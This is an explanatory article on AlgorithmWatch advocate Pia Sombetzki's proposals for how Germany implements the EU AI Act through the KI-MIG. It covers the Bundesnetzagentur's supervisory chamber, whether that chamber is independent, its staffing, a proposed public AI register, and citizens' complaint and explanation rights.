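# Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch on implementing the EU AI Act in Germany

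## Pia Sombetzki's work and the German law she sought to change

Pia Sombetzki is policy and advocacy manager at AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich. Since 2024 she has advised the German parliament, both by invitation and on her own initiative, on how Germany should carry out the European Union's digital laws. The most important of these for her work is the EU's law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in German KI-Verordnung). It has been in force since August 2024 and applies directly in every member state, but each state has to name the authorities that enforce it. Germany did this in July 2026 with the KI-MIG (roughly, "AI market surveillance and innovation promotion act").

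The KI-MIG gives most of the work of implementing the EU AI Act in Germany to the Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA), the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy, telecoms, post and rail. Sombetzki accepted the agency as the central contact point, but had asked for a different law, in which the data protection authorities would supervise the AI that police and migration offices use. She also wanted a compulsory public register of AI in German authorities, an advisory board with civil society members, and a ban on biometric identification in public places.

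She works on automated decision-making, the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people at work, in public offices or on social networks. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), a think tank, hosts her project on how to implement the AI Act well. According to DGAP, she works with people involved in implementation, especially at the German national level, and looks for ways to involve data protection agencies and equality bodies in supervising AI.

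Sombetzki writes openly as an advocate. Her employer, AlgorithmWatch, was co-founded by Lorenz Matzat and Matthias Spielkamp in 2017, according to one of its press releases. The organisation lobbies and campaigns, and it also does research and journalism. Its website includes, for example, an investigation of the face recognition system that the Georgian government bought from a Moscow company. AlgorithmWatch belongs to the Bündnis F5, an alliance of five German digital rights groups. Sombetzki presented the alliance to an international audience in a Wikimania conference session listed on her eventyay speaker page, *Pia Sombetzki*.

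### What the AI Act regulates and what it leaves to member states

The AI Act sorts systems mainly by their use. It prohibits some practices, such as building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or surveillance footage. With some exceptions, it also bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public places. Such systems recognise people at a distance, without their taking part, by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with stored data. In 2026 the EU added bans on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans start on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

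High-risk AI systems may go on the market, but they carry special duties. Some are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement, migration or the courts. Others are parts of products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Certain systems outside the high-risk group carry transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes, and most remaining software carries hardly any duties.

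Duties under the EU AI Act differ for providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them, as the law firm Orrick explains in its guide *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer. Both must keep documentation on high-risk systems. Some deployers must also assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before using them.

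All this follows the pattern of product safety law, as the AI governance expert Lajla Fetic pointed out at a parliamentary hearing on 15 May 2024. She said Germany already has hundreds of market surveillance authorities, for products such as toys, chemicals and electrical goods. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024), the transcript of that hearing, she added that AI is not an ordinary supermarket product, so the new authority would need people who understand fundamental rights as well as people who understand computers.

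The Act leaves the choice of authorities to the member states. Each must name at least one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test AI systems for conformity. Each must also name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems and can act against those that break the rules. One market surveillance authority must serve as the central contact point. States also write part of the rules on fines and may adopt stricter rules on remote biometric identification than the EU's.

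### Her premise: enforcement and national law

Sombetzki's project description at DGAP calls the Act "a humble step forward" with weak provisions that national law could strengthen. Her fullest text, *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* (the national implementation of the European AI regulation) (Sombetzki, 2026), argues that whether the Act counts as an achievement for fundamental rights will depend largely on how effectively its rules are enforced and, where possible, extended at national level.

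That sentence makes two claims, which need different support. The claim about enforcement rests on a mismatch between the Act's aims and its contents. The Act is meant, under Article 1, to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. But Sombetzki notes that most of its provisions deal with technical matters and address providers. People affected by the use of an AI system get few rights. They can complain to a market surveillance authority and ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI. But they can hardly tell when AI has played a part in a decision about them, and people who don't know won't complain. If that is right, much of the protection has to come from authorities with the staff and the will to investigate without waiting for complaints.

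Her best evidence concerns the prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025. Germany had no supervisory structure that could, for instance, take a citizen's complaint about a breach until the KI-MIG closed that gap at the end of July 2026, almost a year and a half later. This was a failure, but the evidence is limited because she names no banned system in her statement that stayed in use because there was nobody to complain to.

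The claim that national law can go further is more contested. An EU regulation is meant to give the single market one set of rules, so a state cannot simply add its own product requirements. At the May 2024 hearing, Nicole Büttner-Thiel, deputy chair of the German startup association, saw little need for national legislation. She said that most founders aim at the European market from the start and that a patchwork of national rules would hinder them. Lina Ehrig of the federation of consumer organisations instead urged Germany to use its leeway to stop private companies, too, from identifying people biometrically in public.

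Sombetzki answers the patchwork objection by being selective about where national law goes further. The Act itself permits stricter rules on remote biometric identification. On a register of AI in public offices, she argues that EU law blocks a national rule only if the rule hampers the free movement of goods and services, and a duty on German authorities to publish what they use does not do that. Her side of the argument seems to me the stronger one on the state's own use of AI.

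A founder in Munich loses nothing when a job centre has to publish which software it uses. This argument would be weaker for national duties on private providers, but Sombetzki asks for few of those.

### From the missed deadline to the KI-MIG

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to set up their supervisory structures, and Germany missed the deadline. There was a first version of the law that August, and a ministry draft followed on 11 September. Sombetzki compared the budgets in these two versions and in the bill that reached parliament in 2026. The August version planned 99.7 posts and 9.79 million euros a year in staff costs for specialist tasks, the September draft gave no breakdown, and the 2026 bill had 33.2 posts and 3.678 million euros. She warned against saving money here. The far-right AfD criticized the bill for the opposite reason, counting 43 new posts at the BNetzA and calling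 the bureaucracy bloated.

The cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026, according to *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026) by the digital industry association Bitkom. The Bundestag first debated it on 20 March and held its expert hearing three days later. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the report of the committee in charge, lists ten experts. Sombetzki attended for AlgorithmWatch, alongside Klaus Müller, the president of the BNetzA, and Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the federal data protection commissioner. Müller's and Specht-Riemenschneider's agencies were rival candidates for supervising police AI.

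On 10 June the committee recommended an amended bill with the votes of the governing CDU/CSU and SPD. The AfD and the Greens voted against it and the Left abstained. In a motion, the Greens asked for an independent advisory board, a binding public register of AI in the federal administration and an end to AI-based biometric identification in public places, all close to what Sombetzki wanted. The Left supported the motion, but the CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted it down.

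The Bundestag (2026) passed the law the next day. On 10 July the Bundesrat (2026), the chamber of the federal states, decided not to call for mediation. The Bundesgesetzblatt published the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) on 28 July, and the law took effect on 29 July, four days short of a year after the EU's deadline.

Two days earlier, on 27 July, the EU's "digital omnibus" on AI had come into force, delaying the duties for high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* identifies the omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone uses in Annex III, including employment and law enforcement, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products start in 2028.

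The postponement changes how much harm Germany's delay did. The delay did little harm on high-risk systems, since even under the old timetable the main duties would have begun four days after the KI-MIG took effect. It mainly harmed enforcement of the prohibitions, which were already binding. The new dates also make the government's first evaluation of the supervisory structure awkwardly early. The KI-MIG requires it within 18 months, by the end of January 2028, when the authorities will have had less than two months of experience with the high-risk duties in Annex III. A further evaluation, due by July 2029, can draw on far more experience.

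### Her texts and the hearings

Sombetzki's approach to the KI-MIG goes back to an earlier law. On 16 February 2024 she alone signed *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung des Ausschuss für Digitales am 21. Februar 2024* (Sombetzki, 2024), a statement on the German bill for the Digital Services Act, the EU's rules for online platforms. She criticised a staffing plan that gave the BNetzA 70.6 additional posts to coordinate enforcement, while the federal criminal police would grow from 44 posts to 450. The police figure was based on a forecast that cases would rise from about 6,000 a year to 720,000, and she found the government's explanation of it inadequate. She asked for deadlines for answering complaints and a research budget of at least 3 million euros, ten times the planned sum. In the medium term she wanted a separate, fully independent agency for digital services.

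Two years later she cited the finished platform law as a model for the KI-MIG. That law provides for an advisory board, requires the head of the coordinating office to have expertise, and gives people who file complaints a single contact for the whole procedure.

She co-wrote her second text, from May 2024, with Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann, then deputy head of policy and advocacy at AlgorithmWatch. Vieth-Ditlmann spoke for the organisation at that month's hearing on national leeway under the AI Act. A text from October 2025 followed the ministry's September draft.

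She took part in the hearing and was the only person to sign the statement of 18 March 2026. The wording is therefore hers, but the demands are also AlgorithmWatch's, since she writes "we" and "our recommendations". In April 2026, while the bill was still in committee, she and Vieth-Ditlmann wrote together again.

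## Independent supervision: which authorities should enforce the AI Act

Sombetzki supports most of the supervisory structure in the KI-MIG. She accepts the BNetzA as central contact point, and in her March 2026 statement she credits it with experience in coordinating other authorities. She also welcomes the agency's coordination and competence centre, which helps other authorities with difficult cases and works towards uniform answers to legal questions. In the long run, she would like a supervisory system that pools resources for most of the EU's digital laws.

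Industry agrees with her up to this point. Kilian (2026) represented the KI Bundesverband, an association of AI companies, at the same hearing and welcomed the choice of the BNetzA because effective enforcement needs uniform supervision. The DIHK, the umbrella organisation of the chambers of commerce, asked for fast, competent and business-friendly supervision.

The bill left AI in products such as medical devices and machines to the authorities that already inspect those products, often state bodies. In March 2026 the Bundesrat, which represents the states, asked the federal government to move this work to the BNetzA so that Germany would not build the same structures twice. The government refused, arguing that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the machine or medical device that contains it (Bundesregierung, 2026).

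Sombetzki stays out of that dispute. Her objection concerns high-risk AI in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, in the courts and in democratic processes. The state is usually the user of such systems, and people can't choose to deal with another institution instead.

### The chamber inside the BNetzA

Under § 4 of the government's bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026), an "independent market surveillance chamber" (UKIM) inside the BNetzA supervises these systems. Its three members are the agency's president, who chairs it, and the two vice-presidents. They decide by simple majority, and the chair's vote breaks a tie. The chamber acts with complete independence and neither seeks nor takes instructions.

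Sombetzki objects that the bill declares this independence without securing it. The BNetzA's advisory board, made up of members of parliament and state representatives, proposes candidates for all three posts, but the federal government makes the final decision. That government is also responsible for the federal police forces and the migration office that the chamber would supervise.

She also doubts the members' expertise. The three divide the agency's work, and one vice-president, who handles only energy, would have an equal vote on a police profiling system. The German platform law, by contrast, requires the head of its coordinating office to know the business models and legal framework of digital services.

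Her alternative is the data protection authorities, which at federal level means the commissioner for data protection and freedom of information. The Bundestag elects the commissioner, who answers only to the law, has a separate section in the federal budget and must have experience and expertise in data protection.

The appointment procedures differ less than it sounds, because the federal government has a say in both and proposes the candidate whom the Bundestag elects as commissioner. But a parliamentary majority has to agree to the commissioner, who has no second role. The BNetzA's president does have one, because part of the agency works under the supervision of the digital ministry. The president would therefore take instructions from a ministry in one role and have to refuse them in the other. The Left objected to this overlap, which seems a more serious problem than the appointment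 procedure.

In October 2025, Sombetzki's first recommendation was independent and competent supervision, without naming an authority. By March, it was that the data protection authorities must provide this supervision. Her detailed argument hardly changed, though. In both texts, she ends it by asking that the law specify how it will secure independence and how supervisors will draw on the data protection authorities' expertise. A thoroughly rebuilt chamber could arguably meet that request.

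### What Article 74(8) requires

She assumes that the AI Act "in principle" assigns these areas to the data protection authorities and that the German plan therefore departs from it. This is too strong as stated, because Article 74(8) requires member states to designate either the data protection authorities or any other authority that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. Germany was therefore free to choose another body that met those conditions.

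Sombetzki also makes a weaker argument, that the provision shows how much independence and expertise in data protection matter in these areas. This is a fair reading, since a substitute has to meet the conditions that apply to data protection authorities themselves. The question is then whether the UKIM meets them.

The bill meets the directive's requirements on some points. Article 43 of the directive expressly allows a government to appoint the members if the procedure is transparent, so the government's final say over appointments, which Sombetzki raises first, is not in itself a breach. The bill also repeats the directive's ban on outside influence and instructions almost word for word. BNetzA employees answer only to the chamber's members while they work for the chamber.

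Other conditions are harder to square with § 4:

- Members must have qualifications and experience, particularly in data protection. § 4 contains no such requirement.
- The authority must choose and have its own staff. The UKIM has a secretariat and otherwise uses the BNetzA's people.
- It must have a separate public budget. The UKIM draws on the BNetzA's funds.
- Members may not hold an incompatible occupation. Whether running the BNetzA is one is at least debatable.

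Sombetzki's points about expertise and the budget thus do more legal work than her point about appointments.

The Bundesrat had similar doubts. On 27 March 2026 it asked the government to examine whether it could involve the data protection authorities in the chamber and respect Articles 41 to 44, to avoid infringement proceedings, in which the European Commission can take a member state to court. The government replied in three sentences that it had already examined the question thoroughly, that the solution did not violate EU law, and that the chamber met the conditions. It did not discuss the conditions individually. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter, but the critics have the better case on the wording of the directive.

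### Why the government preferred the BNetzA

According to the bill's explanatory memorandum, the Bundesregierung considered giving the task to the federal data protection commissioner but rejected the idea. It argued that splitting responsibilities would create disputes about who is in charge and leave companies and public offices with different contacts. It also said that authorities might interpret the Act differently, since data protection authorities focus on fundamental rights and have no experience in product regulation, and that several authorities would compete for scarce AI specialists.

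The worry about splitting responsibilities seems overstated, because the bill already splits them. Product authorities, the financial regulator, media regulators and sixteen states all supervise some AI. A company that sells software to several state police forces will deal with several supervisors whatever happens to the UKIM.

The shortage of specialists is a better argument. A data protection authority would have to learn how to test products and recruit from the same small pool of experts. But the coordination centre at the BNetzA exists to lend expertise to other authorities on request. If it can help a state office that inspects machines, it could presumably help the data protection commissioner.

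The commissioner would have to learn product regulation, while the BNetzA's leadership would have to learn about policing and fundamental rights. The BNetzA's lack of experience looks more dangerous for a system that helps decide whom the police investigate.

The industry association KI Bundesverband sided with the government. In its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026), it welcomed the UKIM in principle, arguing that a specialised, technically competent and organisationally independent supervisor would promote uniform practice and legal certainty. The association assumes that the UKIM would be independent, which Sombetzki disputes.

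The government had also considered making the whole BNetzA independent, or creating a fully independent department within it. It chose a chamber modelled on the agency's existing ruling chambers, which decide regulatory cases, because it judged this the best balance between legal requirements and practicability.

### An example: the Federal Police

Suppose the Federal Police uses a program to rate the reliability of evidence in smuggling investigations, a use the AI Act lists as high-risk. A defence lawyer complains that the program systematically rates testimony lower when the witness needs an interpreter.

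Under the bill, the case goes to the UKIM. The president and vice-presidents of the BNetzA can have their staff demand documents and inspect the system. The staff may not collect files that contain classified material or could expose informants unless the UKIM needs them for its task in the individual case, and the UKIM must then take special precautions. It must also involve the data protection commissioner where data protection is at stake.

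If the chamber finds a breach, it must inform the interior ministry, which supervises the Federal Police, and give the ministry a reasonable time to comment before acting. With most public bodies, a supervisor may skip this step when the matter is urgent, but § 9(3) removes that exception for law enforcement authorities. The chamber must therefore give the ministry time to comment even if the program is doing harm in the meantime.

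Under Sombetzki's proposal, the data protection commissioner would run the investigation. The commissioner already oversees how the Federal Police handles personal data, so one authority could examine the program under both laws. The ministry would keep its right to comment, and the rules on classified material would still apply. These provisions apply to every market surveillance authority, and she does not object to them in her statement. But the commissioner would now make the judgement calls, such as how long the ministry gets to answer or whether to halt a program that the police consider indispensable.

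Only the UKIM is barred from reviewing whether a particular use of biometric identification met the Act's conditions for authorisation. If the police program compared faces instead of rating evidence, the UKIM could check the software but not the order to use it in a given case. Moving the task to the commissioner would remove this limit, unless parliament reinstated it.

The example is about a federal force because most German police officers work for the states, and § 2(6) leaves supervision of state bodies' AI to authorities that each state names. A state can therefore give this job to its own data protection authority, so Sombetzki could still get much of what she argues for at state level without any change in federal law.

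In its reply to the Bundesrat, the German government warned that if coordination between supervisors delayed the assessment of AI systems, this could endanger the police's task of maintaining internal security. It also welcomed close coordination between market surveillance and security authorities. Such coordination is a sensible way to avoid contradictory rulings, but it is also why Sombetzki wants a supervisor with more distance from the government.

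### Staff and money

An independent supervisor also needs staff. Sombetzki criticised the cut of two thirds in the specialist posts planned for the BNetzA, from 99.7 to 33.2.

In the bill's cost estimate, the federal government puts the BNetzA's entire market surveillance of AI, including the UKIM's work, at 28,480 hours a year. At 1,600 hours per person, that is about 18 full-time employees, a thin staff for overseeing everything from hiring software to police systems. The rest of the 33.2 posts cover other tasks, such as complaints and coordination.

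Beyond the reduced number of posts, the bill adds 9.8 posts for administration and 6.3 million euros a year for running costs, including IT, a testing environment for companies and outside experts. Other federal bodies also get staff, including 13 posts at the information security office and 4.6 at the data protection commissioner. The government calls its estimates uncertain and promises to adjust them after an evaluation. Sombetzki doesn't compare the tasks behind the two figures, so her comparison can't show how much of the cut leaves fewer people doing the same work.

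Still, the bill keeps staff costs flat from 2026 to 2029. The duties for high-risk systems start during that period, and the workload can hardly stay the same, so her warning against saving here is reasonable. But her statement gives no estimate for her own model. The commissioner's 4.6 posts are for cooperating with the BNetzA, and supervising police and migration AI as well would require many more.

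### An advisory board with rights of its own

Sombetzki wants people outside government to have a regular role in supervision. The September 2025 draft gave them none, but the 2026 bill tasked the coordination centre with involving civil society, trade unions, business, researchers and the states in an "appropriate, transparent and regular" way. She finds this too vague and asks for an AI advisory board (KI-Beirat) like the one in § 21 of the platform law.

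The board would advise the market surveillance authority on basic questions about applying the AI Act, recommend ways to enforce it effectively and uniformly, and raise scientific, technical and social issues. It would bring in civil society, academics from several disciplines and the perspective of people affected by AI systems.

Such a board can't order anyone to do anything, so its influence depends on what it knows and whether anyone hears it. Most of Sombetzki's conditions follow from this. Members could question the authorities and read documents. The board would adopt its own rules of procedure without a ministry's consent and could commission studies. It would have a secretariat and money for members' expenses, and its meetings would normally be public.

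She first asked for the right to read documents in March 2026; in October she had asked only for a right to put questions. Her example is the exit reports that authorities write after a company has tested a system in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised testing environment. This would need more care than she gives it, because the AI Act allows authorities to publish exit reports only if the company agrees. A board would therefore have to discuss them in private.

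Sombetzki called for a separate digital services agency in 2024, which shows that a board was only ever part of her answer to the problem of independence. An advisory board makes it easier to see what a supervisor does, but it doesn't make the supervisor less dependent on the government.

### Equality bodies and Article 77

According to Sombetzki, Article 77 of the AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, which deal with discrimination, request the documentation that providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep, if they need it for their work. They can then ask for technical tests. Someone who suspects that software rejected them because of their origin has almost no way of proving it alone, but an equality body with access to the documents might be able to.

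But these bodies depend on the market surveillance authorities to cooperate. § 9(4) of the bill requires them to involve the data protection authorities, the future supervisor for the cybersecurity of digital products, and the cartel office when a case concerns those authorities' work. The Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency appeared only in the explanatory memorandum, and Sombetzki wanted it in the law itself. She also wanted Germany to add the anti-discrimination offices of more states and the federal agency for the protection of minors in the media to its list of Article 77 bodies.

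Supervisors can involve the anti-discrimination agency even though § 9(4) does not name it, because the provision introduces the bodies it names with "in particular". § 9(2) also obliges supervisors to exchange information with Article 77 bodies. The government evidently expected the agency to take part, because its cost estimate includes 4,000 hours of work there each year. Yet the agency is missing from the bill's list of federal bodies that need additional money. Naming it in § 9(4) would at least have made it harder to overlook.

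### The supervisory rules as passed

The Bundestag passed the law without changing the government's design for the UKIM. The amendments recommended in the Bundestag's committee report left § 4 as it was. The three members still need no expertise in data protection or AI, and the chamber has no budget of its own. The majority rejected two proposals from the Greens. One was to place the chamber in an independent body along the lines of the platform law. The other was to have the data protection authorities issue binding guidelines for market surveillance, a compromise that would have used their expertise without making them the supervisor.

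The committee did more on coordination, adding a joint committee of federal and state authorities to discuss test cases and work towards uniform practice. It also allowed the coordination centre to offer training on its own initiative, which may cover discrimination by AI systems.

*Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026) puts the final figures at 35.2 specialist posts and 3.889 million euros a year in staff costs. That is two posts more than in the bill and 64.5 fewer than in the August 2025 version.

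Instead of creating an advisory board, the Bundestag adopted a resolution under which its digital committee will consult representatives of public administration, business, civil society and academia every six months. The SPD presented this as a way to involve civil society continuously. The consultations give these representatives a hearing in parliament, but no right to documents, no secretariat and no formal role at the BNetzA. The resolution also doesn't bind later parliaments.

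§ 9(4) stayed as it was and still does not name the anti-discrimination agency. Because the government must include the authorities named in § 9(4) when it evaluates the supervisory structure, the cartel office is now guaranteed a part in both evaluations, but the anti-discrimination agency is not.

In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), Bitkom welcomed the fact that companies would finally know who was responsible for what. According to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*, the opposition and civil society groups criticised gaps in the protection of fundamental rights.

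The evaluation due after three years must consider the authorities' own view of their resources and the opinions of companies, consumer groups and civil society. The law does not list independence among the criteria. The UKIM must also report to the Bundestag every year, and its first report, covering 2026, is due by 31 March 2027.

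## Transparency and complaint: the rights of citizens and workers subject to AI decisions

Even an independent supervisor depends partly on people reporting problems. Sombetzki doubts that many will, because people seldom know that AI was involved in a decision about them.

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account, but the complainant has no right to a ruling on their own case. Under Article 86, people seriously affected by a decision can ask the company or public office that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure.

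Sombetzki considers it extremely unlikely that individuals will make effective use of the right to an explanation in Article 86 without practical help. She does not mention Article 26(11), which partly addresses this concern. Anyone who uses an Annex III system to make or prepare decisions about people must tell them so, with separate rules for law enforcement. This duty starts in December 2027 with the other high-risk duties, and the right to an explanation will probably be of little use before then. After that, her concern will mainly apply to software outside the high-risk category and to offices that ignore the duty.

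### An example: a refused unemployment benefit

Suppose a bricklayer applies to the Federal Employment Agency for unemployment benefit. A program processes his employment records and counts too few months of work for him to qualify, but it has missed eight months he worked in Austria. A caseworker adopts the result, and the agency refuses the benefit.

Checking whether someone qualifies for such a benefit is a high-risk use. The agency would therefore have to tell him about the program and, if he asked, explain its role. He could also look it up in the EU database set up under Article 71, where providers register high-risk systems and public authorities register their use of them. The provider's entry would describe the program's purpose, the kind of data it uses and roughly how it works. The agency's entry would include contact details and summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection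 impact assessments.

He probably wouldn't learn from either entry that the program has trouble with foreign records. In the register that Sombetzki proposes, the agency would also have to list the risks it had identified and its measures against them. If it had noted there that caseworkers must check foreign employment by hand, he would know what to write in his objection, which he normally has to file within a month. This assumes that the agency had noticed the weakness and recorded it honestly.

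The German register would help the bricklayer more if the provider argued that the program only prepares the caseworker's assessment. The AI Act can exempt such systems from the high-risk category. If the program were exempt, he would lose his right to an explanation under Article 86, and the agency would not have to register its use of the program in the EU database. The agency would still have to enter the program in the German register, which covers AI at every level of risk.

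### What authorities would have to publish

Sombetzki wants the BNetzA to run the register. She relies on a design that AlgorithmWatch developed with the public administration research institute FÖV Speyer and NExT, a network of experts on digital administration. FÖV Speyer names the Netherlands among the pioneers that inspired the design.

Sombetzki's colleagues and partners designed the register. In *Ein verbindliches KI-Transparenzregister für Deutschland*, Vieth-Ditlmann, Lorenz and Botta (2025) propose that every authority enter the AI systems it uses or has used in regular operation. Each entry would state who is responsible, what the system does and why, what kind of data it uses, and when the authority switched it on or off. It would also give the risk category, the risks and countermeasures, and the results of any impact assessments. Pilot projects would stay out because they change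 often and would clutter the register.

The EU database covers only high-risk systems, and the public can't see its entries on policing, migration or border control. The German design has no such blanket exceptions. An authority that wanted to keep a system secret would have to justify the secrecy case by case to the body supervising the register, which would regularly report on these decisions.

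Sombetzki would include more in the register in some areas. She wants authorities to define the problem a system is meant to solve, name the people responsible for designing and introducing it, and disclose its energy use and emissions. But an energy figure would hardly help the bricklayer, and Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues warn that an overloaded register becomes less transparent.

Sombetzki says that transparency should apply to all automated decision systems in public offices, while the design uses the AI Act's definition of AI. Her broader approach is better because a simple program with fixed rules may fall outside that definition and still miss the eight months in Austria.

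Germany already has a voluntary platform, the "marketplace of AI opportunities" (Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten), now run by the digital ministry. It is meant to show ministries and agencies what AI can do and which applications others use. Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues report that it listed only 48 applications in regular use in April 2025. They also criticise the lack of quality checks and say that many entries are hard to understand. The number may have grown since, but as long as entries are voluntary, someone who finds no entry for an office can't conclude that it uses no AI.

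### Which authorities the law could bind

The Bundestag can impose a register on federal authorities such as the Employment Agency. It can make rules for state authorities only where they carry out federal law. Its rules might therefore cover a city office that pays housing benefit under a federal statute, but would not cover a state's own program for assigning teachers to schools.

Vieth-Ditlmann and colleagues want to amend the constitution so that one register can cover both the federal and state levels. Their second choice is a treaty between the federation and the states. Supervision would probably be less efficient under a treaty, because a central supervisor would intrude on the states' powers. Sombetzki asked for the KI-MIG to provide for a federal register that states and municipalities could use as a model. This was more realistic, because a constitutional amendment needs two-thirds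 majorities in both chambers.

Sombetzki says EU law permits a national register as long as it doesn't hamper trade, and cites *Ein KI-Transparenzregister für die öffentliche Verwaltung* (Botta et al., 2025). The paper argues that a national register is allowed because the EU has no general power over its members' administrative law, but adds that the register must not obstruct the AI Act's own transparency duties.

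The Act's first recital rules out national restrictions on the use of AI unless the Act expressly authorises them. A critic could cite this against requiring offices to publish their software, but they would still be allowed to use it, so calling the requirement a restriction is a stretch. This defence is weaker if providers have to reveal trade secrets to sell to German authorities. The register design allows for this, with such interests weighed case by case.

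Sombetzki also points to the Netherlands, which already has a national register. She argues that if EU lawmakers had wanted their database to replace it, they would have had to say so. This is decent evidence that the two can coexist, but weaker evidence that a state may compel its authorities to take part, because the Dutch register started in December 2022 with voluntary entries.

### Does a register add bureaucracy?

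Offices that already have to document high-risk systems and register them with the EU may not welcome a second register. Sombetzki answers that an interface with the EU database would avoid duplicate structures and that the register could replace voluntary platforms such as the marketplace. Authorities could also find and reuse each other's software instead of developing it twice.

This is convincing for high-risk systems, where the office has to collect most of the information anyway. But a chatbot that gives a town hall's opening hours would also need an entry on risks and countermeasures, which the AI Act does not require.

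Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann (2023) offered a better answer in *Stellungnahme zum Antrag der Fraktion der FDP*, a statement for the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia. They recommended an impact assessment in two stages. Staff first answer a short list of questions, such as whether the harm from a wrong decision is fully reversible. They write a detailed transparency report only if the answers point to a need for one. A standardised summary of the results then goes into a public register. An office would need a few minutes to assess the chatbot and rather longer for the benefit program. Sombetzki did not repeat this recommendation in her March 2026 statement.

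She also gives no estimate there of what the register would cost the BNetzA, although she warns that the agency will have too few staff.

The Bundestag did not create the register. The Greens proposed building it from the marketplace, but their motion failed. The Bundestag's committee report contains no specific argument against this, though the CDU/CSU praised the bill for using existing structures instead of creating new bureaucracy. The only register in the KI-MIG, under § 20, covers high-risk AI in critical infrastructure. The AI Act requires this register, and the public cannot access it.

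The national register was still one of AlgorithmWatch's aims in July 2026, according to *Einführung eines umfassenden KI-Transparenzregisters* (2024), an entry in the Lobbyregister, the Bundestag's public record of lobbying.

### One contact for complaints

So many authorities supervise AI in Germany that few people will know where to complain. In October 2025, Sombetzki asked for a single contact who would remain available throughout the procedure, as the German platform law provides. In March 2026, she also asked for a central online portal.

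She got part of this. On 29 July 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it was now the contact point for complaints about breaches of the AI Act. Under § 8 of the law, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, it forwards any complaint that another supervisory authority is responsible for and tells the complainant which one. But it does not have to remain the complainant's contact after that.

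The bricklayer would hardly notice this, because the BNetzA supervises the Employment Agency's program. If a city office had refused him housing benefit, his complaint would go to an authority his state has named. Complaints about federal tax authorities take an odder route, because the BNetzA may act against them only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two don't agree in time, the ministry takes over the case, even though it is responsible for the tax authorities.

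Sombetzki had more success with the design of the complaints system. In its September 2025 draft, the ministry promised that the system would be "easily accessible, barrier-free and user-friendly". The government replaced this in its bill with a reference to the technical rules on accessible IT, and she asked it to restore the old wording. The Bundestag did so, and its committee explained that the promise also covers the forwarding of complaints.

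Like Sombetzki, the consumer federation Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband called for an accessible, user-friendly complaints system in *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (2026), its statement for the same hearing. The final text follows the federation more closely than Sombetzki, since it adds that people must be able to submit sufficiently precise and well-founded complaints. Good forms and helpful questions could make that easier. But if officials treat precision as a condition, it will hurt people who know only that a computer was somehow involved.

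The consumer federation also wanted the law to make clear that supervisors enforce the right to an explanation. The committee confirmed this in its report but not in the law itself. Under § 15, users of high-risk AI in areas such as employment or essential services can be fined up to 50,000 euros if they fail to give the explanation. Public authorities are exempt from fines, so the Employment Agency, unlike a private company, could ignore the bricklayer's request without being fined. The BNetzA can still take other measures against the agency.

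The majority also rejected a Green proposal to set binding deadlines and publish analyses of complaints. Sombetzki had asked for deadlines in the platform law in 2024, but did not repeat the demand for AI in March 2026. She did want the BNetzA to help people use their rights, for instance with information campaigns. But its duty to provide guidance under § 12 is aimed at those who must comply with the Act, such as companies and public offices.

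### AI at work: Sombetzki's statement and AlgorithmWatch's research

Sombetzki's field includes automated decisions at work, but she appears to have published nothing under her own name on algorithmic management or employee data. The closest is her 2023 statement with Vieth-Ditlmann, which deals with workers as users of AI, specifically civil servants who use chatbots such as ChatGPT.

The two authors asked for binding guidelines for these staff, because a chatbot can produce false or discriminatory text and the official who relies on it is responsible. In an example they took from Hamburg's data protection commissioner, a chatbot recommends preferring men with glasses for a vacancy, and the official must follow equal treatment law instead of the recommendation. They also cited the EU Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on the credit agency Schufa, which treated the automated calculation of a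 credit score as a potentially prohibited automated decision. They argued by analogy that data protection law could also restrict AI that only drafts a decision for an official to sign.

*Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines algorithmic management as the use of computer-programmed procedures, with or without AI, to coordinate labour in an organisation. Such software may assign shifts, give instructions, assess performance or distribute rewards and penalties. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a report from Oxford, adds hiring, pay and dismissal to these uses, and warns that the amount and intimacy of the data intensify harm to privacy.

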